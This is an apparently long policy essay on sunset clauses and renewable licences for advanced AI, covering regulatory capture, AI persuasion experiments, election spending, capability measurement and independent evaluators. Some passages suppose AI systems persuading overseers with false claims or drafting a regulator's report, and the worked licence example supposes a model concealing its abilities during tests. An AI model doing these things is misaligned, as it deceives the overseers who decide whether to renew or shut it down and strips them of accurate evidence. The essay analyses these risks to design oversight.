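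AI is in wide use, and stopping it would be expensive, but nobody has shown that Americans couldn't manage without it. The main risk to monitor is the loss of backup skills, because AI use can fall in a week, while training people in those skills takes years.

### Who supplies the evidence

Overseers relied on licence holders for information long before AI, as the copied passages in the NRC's reactor reviews suggest. The agency now makes modest use of AI to streamline its written evaluations, and it doesn't need AI to reach a decision.

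The risk grows if the regulator and the applicant use the same model for analysis. Suppose the applicant and the reviewer each miss a given hazard 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it in 1 percent of cases. If they share a model and the reviewer misses the hazard in 80 percent of the cases where the applicant did, both miss it in 8 percent of cases, though the review looks just as thorough.

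Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to turn increasingly to AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. People who want to check the AI's work may then need more AI. This is a forecast, but the motive is clear, because AI can read a thousand-page application in minutes.

When the technology is AI, overseers also need to know what the models can do, and much of the evidence comes from the developers, as it did when OpenAI released Astra. But governments can still gather their own evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, supported the persuasion research by Hackenburg and colleagues and employs several of the researchers. They tested models from four American companies and published results that those companies might have preferred not to publicize.

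### Persuasion in fourteen minutes

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the three experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The persuader was either a person or an AI model, and nobody told the participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

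The human persuaders included international debating champions, who had weeks to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The researchers later coached some of them by letting them practise against the AI that had beaten them.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
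| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence.

The AI seems to have won by writing more. It answered within a second and wrote 294 words at a time, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. It did no better than the coached debaters when limited to human length and speed. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

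Those findings are worrying for a renewal hearing, in which a licence holder could overwhelm officials with plausible claims. But when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. A single conversation early in a licence term would therefore have little effect by the renewal date, while a campaign in the last few weeks might have a large one. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

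The experiments also somewhat overstate how persuasive the AI would be with legislators. Participants were paid to keep talking, and the persuaders were strangers. A senator can close the chat window, and may trust a colleague of twenty years over any chatbot. Opponents of renewal can also use AI, which might cancel out the advantage. The exception is when a licence holder supplies the AI to both sides, because it could decide which positions its models will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility, which fits the objection best.

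### Election money

Licence holders can also try to choose their overseers. Two networks of political action committees, which raise and spend money to influence elections, fought over AI regulation in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter rules. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by the group's main committee, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

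The table uses early results from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |

The success rates are weak evidence of influence. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, and both networks largely stayed out of the general elections after fighting over primaries, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

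The money had mixed results in individual races. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. He lost, although Public First had spent $15 million to help him. After the victory, OpenAI's employees protested, and Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million. In South Carolina, a heavily Republican state, the network spent $4.1 million to help a Republican Senate candidate, who still lost. In Florida, it spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and came out in favor of state AI regulation.

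Money didn't buy the AI industry a friendly Congress in 2026, but the industry may not need one. Leading the Future's spokesman, quoted by NDTV Profit, said that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so an industry with 41 reliable senators can block most new safeguards. But those 41 couldn't save a permission that was about to expire, because renewing it would also take 60 votes. Election spending is therefore worth much less to a licence holder if the licence lapses when Congress deadlocks.

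A subtler worry is that both networks get most of their funds from the technology industry. They disagree about regulation, but both promote AI. A legislator who hears from both will hear a real argument about how to regulate AI, but may not hear from anyone who wants to do without it.

### Enforcement, and growing up with AI

The US government has shown that it can force a leading model offline within hours, but it has been less decisive in enforcing chip restrictions. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, on suspicion of smuggling restricted chips to China. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Lau and colleagues. A Commerce spokesman said that the department had followed proper procedure. In November 2026, after the case had become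 a public scandal, Commerce added Megaspeed to its export restriction list. Publicity may have made the department readier to use a power it already had.

If the objection is right, people raised with a technology will also judge it by standards it helped to set, much as a driver who never learned to read a map regards satellite navigation as a necessity. American polls so far suggest the opposite. In October 2026, 65 percent of adults under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those aged 40 and over, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. But most people in their mid-twenties had left school before chatbots became common, so a fair test will have to wait until today's schoolchildren are adults.

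### How the losses could feed one another

None of these changes has disabled American overseers on its own, but *Gradual Disempowerment* gives a reason to consider them together. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people for two reasons. People steer them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and economies and governments also depend on people in less visible ways. Workers earn about 60 percent of American national income, and a state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will carry out its orders.

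If AI replaces most of the work governments need people to do, voters will have little leverage beyond their votes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and tend to listen to them less. English history also fits the argument, since William III could not keep his army without Parliament's help. A government funded by taxes on AI companies and guarded by machines would not depend on its people for money or soldiers.

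The losses then spread, because companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which can win them friendlier laws and more profit. Remedies can shift the problem instead of solving it. If the state taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, for example, people are richer, but they depend on the state, which depends on the AI companies.

If each of the four conditions has a 0.9 chance of holding, *r* is 0.66. If growing dependence on the technology cuts the chance that society can cope with stopping to 0.6, *r* falls to 0.44. If the same dependence also lowers the other three chances to 0.8 each, because regulators use the technology, its owners fund campaigns and officials hesitate to enforce the law, *r* falls to 0.31.

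The argument is theoretical and describes a world in which machines can do nearly all human work. It is also hard to test, since Kulveit and colleagues expect the early stages to look like prosperity. They do suggest measurements, such as the share of big corporate decisions that AI systems make and the share of popular culture that AI produces. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. This matters here because refusing an early renewal would interrupt that progress. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about the mechanism, their argument is a reason to hold the first vote soon, while people still have the power to refuse.

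### The overseers who turned against AI

If AI were steadily winning over its overseers, American politics in 2026 should have become friendlier to it. The opposite happened.

The public was already wary of AI. In September 2025, 80 percent of adults told Gallup they wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development, according to Gold. In March 2026, 57 percent of voters in the NBC poll thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. By election day in November, two thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll expected AI to do society more harm than good. The last two figures come from different questions asked of different groups, so the rise between them may be smaller than it looks.

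The political consequences changed more clearly. Opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had called his state the future "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing permits for new data centers. An advocacy group then found that some permits were still going out, and the state had to shut down its automatic permit system (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Abbott still lost the election to a Democrat who had promised a moratorium.

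How much AI contributed to the Democrats' victory is less clear. In NBC's exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centers crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor. But Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that only 1 percent chose AI as the issue that drove their vote, the lowest figure for any option on his list. These results can both be true, because many people who say data centers matter when asked about them directly pick something else when asked what matters most. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) similarly reports, from a separate exit poll, that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue.

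Legislators have reacted as if the issue could cost them their seats. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes bills that members of both parties proposed after the Hugging Face break-in, covering audits, shutdown switches and the tracking of AI agents. In November, more than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with leaders from both parties. Democrats will take over in January with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and their incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. Some of those chairs are also lobbying against a special House panel on AI, to protect their committees' jurisdiction.

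Nuclear power is an older example of overseers becoming stricter while a technology spread. Dozens of American reactors were running when one at Three Mile Island partly melted down in March 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for a time and demanded better operator training, control rooms and emergency plans. It kept the undamaged reactor next door shut until 1985. The industry was large and well connected, but the accident gave regulators evidence that no company could explain away. The precedent is only partly reassuring for AI, because an AI system, unlike a reactor, can argue its own case or draft a regulator's report.

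### Captured, alarmed or better informed

Overseers need to spare benign technologies as well as stop harmful ones, so a sunset clause doesn't necessarily work better when they turn against a technology. Capture makes them less likely to refuse any technology, harmful or benign, while alarm makes them more likely to. Better information helps them tell harmful technologies from benign ones. The table applies the earlier formula for the value of being able to stop, 6*r* − 7*s*, to invented figures.

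| Overseers | Harmful technology refused (*r*) | Benign technology refused (*s*) | Value of the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 10% | 2.3 |
| Captured | 20% | 4% | 0.9 |
| Alarmed | 80% | 50% | 1.3 |
| Better informed | 80% | 4% | 4.5 |

Alarmed overseers stop four in five harmful technologies, but they also stop half of the good ones, so the option is worth less than it was at the start. One can tell which change has taken place by looking at how overseers treat the harmless cases.

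By that standard, the data center votes look more like alarm about AI than learning about it, though they may be a sensible response to data centers. In an August 2026 survey described in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 28 percent of respondents raised environmental worries, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent their utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said that voters felt the world was "less and less in their control" rather than being angry about one specific thing (quoted by Mills). That is a fair complaint under the consent argument, since nobody had asked these voters for permission, but it isn't evidence of danger.

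Elsewhere the public draws finer distinctions. Half of Americans said in October that AI was good for them personally, while 57 percent called it bad for society. In the CBS survey, people expected AI to help with medical discoveries, wanted it slowed but not stopped, and thought that companies couldn't manage it alone. Legislators' bills also target particular dangers, whereas a panicking legislature would more likely have tried to ban everything. Some bills do this poorly, since the AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered the break-in that inspired it.

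Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, thinks AI executives' own public warnings reinforced people's anxieties. President Trump dismissed those warnings and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Whether or not he was right to dismiss the warnings, his question points to a weakness in oversight. Much of what overseers know about the dangers of AI comes from companies that chose to disclose it and could choose to disclose less, so even overseers who are hostile to the industry may depend on it for information.

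On balance, the 2026 evidence counts against the claim that AI has already captured its overseers in Congress or among voters. It is much weaker evidence against the prediction that dependence on AI will weaken their oversight later. Someone who votes against a new data center gives up very little, since they can still use a chatbot that evening. No large group of voters has yet had to choose whether to give up AI they rely on.

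### The car as a hard case

In a sense, people have made that choice about cars for a century. Drivers keep renewing their licences and registrations, and hardly anyone proposes to ban driving. If near-universal renewal proves consent, people have consented to cars more than to almost any other machine.

There is a good case that the consent is informed. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. The deaths, pollution and traffic jams are all public knowledge, and anyone can measure them without a carmaker's permission. Overseers have also acted on this information by requiring seat belts and airbags and by taking lead out of petrol.

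But each person decides individually whether to renew, in a town already built around cars. Suppose that owning a car costs a resident 6 a year, and living without one costs 10 in lost time and missed jobs, so everyone keeps a car. In a town with good buses and nearby shops, living without a car would cost only 3. Every resident would prefer that town, but none can create it by giving up their own car. So they all keep renewing, just as they would if they loved driving.

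Collingridge used the car as his example of entrenchment because overseers have kept the power to change it but have largely lost the power to refuse it. After Three Mile Island, regulators similarly made reactors safer without closing the industry. The power to change a technology may be enough in many cases, because most of the harm comes from features that a rule can change, but it wouldn't be enough for a technology whose main danger is inseparable from its use.

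One way to separate consent from dependence is to let people try the alternative before they vote. From January to July 2006, Stockholm charged drivers for entering and leaving the inner city and ran extra buses. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. Most residents had opposed the charge beforehand, but in a referendum that September, after the trial had ended, a small majority of the city's voters chose to bring it back. Their earlier opposition was sincere but rested on a guess about life with less driving. Nobody had to give up cars altogether during the trial. Several surrounding towns, where more people depended on driving, held their own votes and rejected the charge.

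## Designs meant to withstand changed overseers

Trials like Stockholm's protect overseers' judgement. Other designs protect their information, keep the cost of stopping bearable or make a stop enforceable.

### Shorter terms

A short authorization term leaves less time for people to become dependent on a technology and for its owner to win over the overseers. The right length depends on how fast the technology changes.

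One measure of AI capability is the length of software task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in January that this length had doubled every 196 days since 2019. The doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The table shows how much longer the tasks become within one licence term.

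| Licence term | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 4 times |
| One year | 3.3 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| Three years | 35 times | 512 times | 4,096 times |

A three-year term spans about five doublings at the slow rate and nine at the middle rate of one every four months. Small differences in doubling time compound, so using 131 days instead of exactly four months cuts the three-year increase from 512-fold to about 330-fold.

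METR warns against taking its longest estimates literally. As of January, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the times for the rest. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the best models could by then do nearly all the tasks in the test. METR added much longer tasks in November, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

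The tasks also favour AI because a computer can check the answers. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data to argue that extrapolating METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in real work. He is probably right that a 500-fold rise in task length would not change an economy 500-fold. But the company data also show fast change. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October.

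More frequent votes have a drawback. Suppose *r*, the chance that overseers refuse a harmful technology, is one half when the licence starts and halves every year. Suppose they also mistakenly refuse a benign technology 10 percent of the time, and that the votes are independent.

| Term | Votes in three years | Harmful technology stopped | Benign technology stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 1 | 6% | 10% |
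| One year | 3 | 38% | 27% |
| Six months | 6 | 70% | 47% |

Short terms stop more harmful technologies because more votes take place while overseers can still refuse, but they also stop more good ones. Real votes would be less independent, so both effects would be smaller.

A term also has to be longer than the review. METR needed 11 weeks to study one question at one company. If reviews regularly outlast terms, legislators will add extensions, as the EU did for glyphosate, and the end date will lose its force. For now, the shortest workable term for AI is probably about a year.

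### Re-approval when the system changes

A developer could get a weak model approved in January and replace it with a much stronger one in March. An event trigger prevents this by requiring new approval when the system changes or crosses a threshold, so overseers don't have to rely on outdated information.

Aviation has such a rule for the software tools that engineers use in certification. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes three cases under the standard DO-330:

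- If the tool, its requirements and its operating environment are all unchanged, its approval still counts.
- If only the environment has changed, the approval counts if the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent.
- If the tool has changed, it needs a new approval, limited to the aspects that the change affects.

The features most worth copying are that the applicant has the burden of proof and that the approval is invalid by default. Zietsman uses the comparison with aviation to promote his own checklist for AI instructions, and he reports that aviation's software rules don't work for AI because nobody can trace a trained model's behaviour to written requirements. The FDA has a more flexible version for medical AI, in which the manufacturer sets out in advance the permitted changes and the performance limits that would require a new submission.

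Somebody still has to decide whether the event has occurred. Anthropic promised stronger security by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August it said that it had not reached that point. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best estimate for October, which was that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Cotra's conclusion that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. With such a wide range, the company and its critics can disagree in good faith. A licence could settle the matter by treating the threshold as crossed whenever it falls within the plausible range, unless the developer shows otherwise.

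Review triggers based only on changes to a system miss changes in the society around it. Hospitals can become unable to do without a model that has stayed the same for two years. A licence therefore also needs triggers based on how widely people use the system, and an expiry date so that renewal can take account of changes nobody thought to list.

### Tests written in advance

El Salvador's legislators never specified a murder rate at which they could end the state of emergency. If legislators write the renewal test before a technology spreads, people who don't yet depend on it set the standard.

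*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a certificate with an expiry date and a minimum score on each of five measures, including human control and the quality of records. For safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's margin of error must also meet the minimum. The proposal is one engineer's blueprint, but its treatment of uncertainty is useful. If a licence covered only models that can do tasks of up to 24 hours, Opus 4.6 would pass on METR's central estimate of 12 hours but fail on the upper end of the estimate's range, 66 hours. Counting uncertainty against applicants gives them a reason to pay for better tests, though it would also stop some harmless models because the tests were poor.

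Even a precise test may measure the wrong thing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results are informative about behaviour outside the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, expect any fixed threshold to become obsolete. They recommend that a competent body conduct regular reviews, with a purpose clause limiting what it may change. For renewal decisions, the legislature could fix the acceptable level of risk and let that body replace the tests used to measure it when they go out of date.

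The applicant should not make the changes itself. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, including warning signs to test for, before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released its first model under third-level protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the policy then in force set broad capability thresholds for the fourth level but lacked the detailed warning-sign tests. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the original promise.

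### Citizens chosen by lot

If officials pick decision-makers at random a few weeks before a reauthorization decision, a licence holder can't lobby them for years or spend money on their elections, as it can with legislators.

Ireland asked a panel of 99 randomly chosen citizens to consider its constitutional ban on abortion. The panel recommended change in 2017, and about two thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. In France, a panel of 150 citizens proposed climate measures in 2020, but the government and parliament dropped or weakened many of them. Both panels could only advise, and a panel meant to restrain a technology would need the legal power to refuse renewal.

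The panel should also be large. If 55 percent of the public would refuse after hearing the evidence, a random panel of 99 has about an 84 percent chance of refusing by majority, and a panel of 500 has about a 99 percent chance.

Random selection removes the influence of election money but does not reduce dependence, because the panellists come from the same society as everyone else. They may also be easy to persuade, because they would vote within days of hearing the arguments, before the effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had time to fade. The law should therefore ban private contact with the licence holder and keep the holder's own AI out of the panel's work. Because panellists, unlike legislators, do not answer to voters, the legislature should be able to overrule them in a recorded vote.

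### Evaluators inside the companies

Panels and legislators need evidence from someone other than the licence holder. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included outside evaluation.

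Anthropic's first choice was the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued against such ties in an open letter. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) agrees that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

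The companies and the evaluators also disagreed about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October, though both companies disputed parts of that account. Ten days later, Anthropic announced better terms for METR, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR can publicly question the redactions. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need its approval to publish.

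On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and publish two reports. It may publish employees' statements only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but finds they fall short of Altman's pledge.

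Staff may also hesitate to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of research speed that began before the September pledge, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. That is a good reason to keep evidence from competitors,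 but not from the people who decide on a licence. A renewal law could give those people the full report in confidence and treat anything withheld from them as missing evidence.

Evaluation teams can also be too small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared the evaluators to bank examiners, and Krell replies that large banks get whole teams of examiners. Bank examiners also work for the government, so a bank cannot choose or dismiss them. AI evaluators could have similar protection if every licence holder paid into a public fund and the regulator assigned the teams. Rotating the teams would make them less likely to become too friendly with the company.

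### Larger majorities for each renewal

Ackerman's rising majorities would make it harder for a licence holder to turn slowly growing support into a permanent licence. But support for a technology may grow because it works well, and a useful medicine shouldn't need more votes each time it proves itself. The rule fits better if it applies only to renewals against the advice of the evaluators or the panel. The first such renewal might need 60 percent of the vote and the second 70 percent.

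### Usage caps and longer rehearsals

None of these judges can refuse renewal if hospitals would stop working the next day. A cap on the technology's use in critical services keeps the disruption from a shutdown bearable.

Let *c* be the share of a service that depends on the licensed AI, and *b* the share of the AI's work that backups could take over within a week. After a shutdown, the service would run at 1 − *c* + *bc* of its normal level. If the service must stay at or above a minimum level *m*, the cap is

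*c* ≤ (1 − *m*)/(1 − *b*).

If a hospital must be able to keep 80 percent of its scan readings going without AI, and its backups can replace a third of the AI's work, at most 30 percent of the readings may depend on AI. If the backups can replace three quarters, the cap rises to 80 percent. Hospitals that want to use more AI would therefore have a reason to maintain their backups.

A rehearsal is the way to measure *b*. A drill of a few hours tests the switch and the backup software, but finding out whether staff still have the necessary skills may take several days. Airlines face a similar problem. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged them to have pilots fly by hand more often, because it feared that constant use of the autopilot would weaken their skills.

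Caps will make some patients wait longer for a result that AI could have given at once. A hospital could also easily get around a cap by buying three products that all run on the same model, so the limit should apply to the underlying model. And a cap on hospitals doesn't reduce investors' dependence on AI, so their losses could still frighten legislators into renewing.

### Who can repeal the expiry date?

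If an ordinary law sets an end date, another ordinary law can remove it, as Congress did for 14 of the Patriot Act's powers. A licence holder can therefore ask for the end date to be removed whenever its own support is highest, without waiting for the renewal vote.

| Where the law sets the date | Who can remove it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law | The same majorities that could renew the licence | A captured majority can repeal it in one vote |
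| Constitution | Usually a larger majority, sometimes in several bodies | A badly chosen rule is also hard to correct |
| Treaty | The member states together, or one state for itself by leaving | A powerful state can leave |

In the United States, an end date in ordinary law is therefore usually safe until the technology's supporters control both chambers and the presidency.

A constitutional rule is harder to remove than an ordinary law. An American amendment generally needs approval from two thirds of both chambers of Congress and three quarters of the states. A determined public can still meet that threshold, and the country repealed its constitutional ban on alcohol in December 1933, less than 14 years after it took effect in January 1920. Sweden requires parliament to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with an election in between, which gives voters a chance to react. El Salvador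 had a similar safeguard until January 2025, when President Bukele's party used its votes in the legislature to remove it.

Because technical details become outdated, a constitution should say only that permission for certain technologies must expire within a set number of years. Jefferson might have objected that even this binds later generations. It does require them to decide whether to renew the permission, but it doesn't dictate the outcome.

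A treaty brings in overseers from other countries, whose politicians owe less to the company that holds the licence. But governments can usually withdraw. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A treaty also takes years to negotiate and needs inspections that its members trust. The realistic place to start is an ordinary law with a clause that delays any repeal until after the next election. A later majority could repeal that clause too, but it would have to do so openly.

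### A blocking minority, brinkmanship and foreign rivals

An expiry date lets a minority, such as 41 members of the US Senate, stop a good technology by blocking its renewal. A temporary, narrower licence can let some use continue, and supporters can apply again after a lapse. Expiry dates would still stop some useful technologies, so legislators should reserve them for technologies that could do severe or irreversible harm.

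Deadlines also encourage brinkmanship, as when unrelated demands held up the renewal of Section 702. Legislators could require a separate vote on each licence at least a month before it expires, though they can often waive their own rules. Giving both sides something to lose if they don't agree probably helps more.

The hardest objection to answer is that countries without such limits could pull ahead. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a developer that stops for three months falls behind by a factor of 1.7, and one that stops for a year by a factor of 8. If it doubles every seven months, the factors are about 1.3 and 3.3. The objection already has powerful supporters. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Amodei when he called for slower development, but President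 Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not.

These factors apply only if a lapse stops development, because research can continue if the lapse stops only sales. A country that refuses a harmful technology also avoids the harm, so it loses little when most of the damage would have happened at home, as with a chatbot that makes schoolchildren learn less. The objection is much stronger for military uses and for dangers that cross borders. If a rival would build the same dangerous system anyway, a country that refuses it gives up the benefits without removing much of the risk. Only an agreement with the rival solves that problem, and a domestic licence can at most prepare for one by showing that its limits are enforceable.

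### A worked licence for advanced AI

The licence below combines these designs. Its numbers are illustrative.

| Feature | Rule |
|---|---|
| Scope | One developer's most capable models, for internal use and as a hosted service |
| Term | One year, with earlier re-approval for a stronger model, a serious incident or use above the caps |
| Default | The licence lapses, and services then have up to 90 days to switch to backups |
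| Judge | A panel of 500 citizens chosen by lot, then the legislature |
| Renewal test | Risk limits fixed when the licence begins, with doubtful results counting against the developer |
| Shutdown rehearsal | Three days in the eighth month, on dates the developer and its customers don't know in advance |

The developer applies after six months. Evaluators assigned by the regulator spend about three months on the tests, and the rehearsal takes place during that time. The panel sees the full results and votes in the tenth month, and the legislature votes in the eleventh.

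If the model fails the test or the panel refuses, the licence ends unless 60 percent of both chambers vote to renew it. If the model passes and the panel approves, the legislature can renew the licence for another year by ordinary law. If the legislature then can't agree, the developer gets one six-month temporary licence. During that time, the developer can keep serving existing customers but can't introduce a stronger model or expand in critical services. The law doesn't allow a second temporary licence, since repeated extensions could keep the technology in use indefinitely.

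In the legislature from the earlier example, the first chamber opposes the technology by 55 votes to 45, while the second chamber and the president support it. If the model passes its test and the panel approves, but the first chamber rejects the renewal bill, the temporary licence begins when the year ends. The developer keeps its income but has to hold back its next model while competitors release theirs, so it has a reason to offer concessions. Opponents also have a reason to bargain, because customers who rely on the model will blame them if it disappears. If the two chambers still disagree after six months, the licence lapses even though the model passed its test, because renewal requires the legislature's consent.

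Suppose instead that the evaluators find the model concealing its abilities during tests. The temporary licence isn't available, and an override can't get the 60 percent it needs in the first chamber. The licence lapses at the end of the year, and the regulator can order data centres to stop running the model, using chip licences as well to enforce this if they exist by then. The developer's allies in the second chamber try to save the licence by adding a repeal of the expiry date to the defence budget. The first chamber votes the repeal down, 55 to 45. If the developer had won over six of those 55 members, the repeal would have passed and also abolished the panel and the renewal test.
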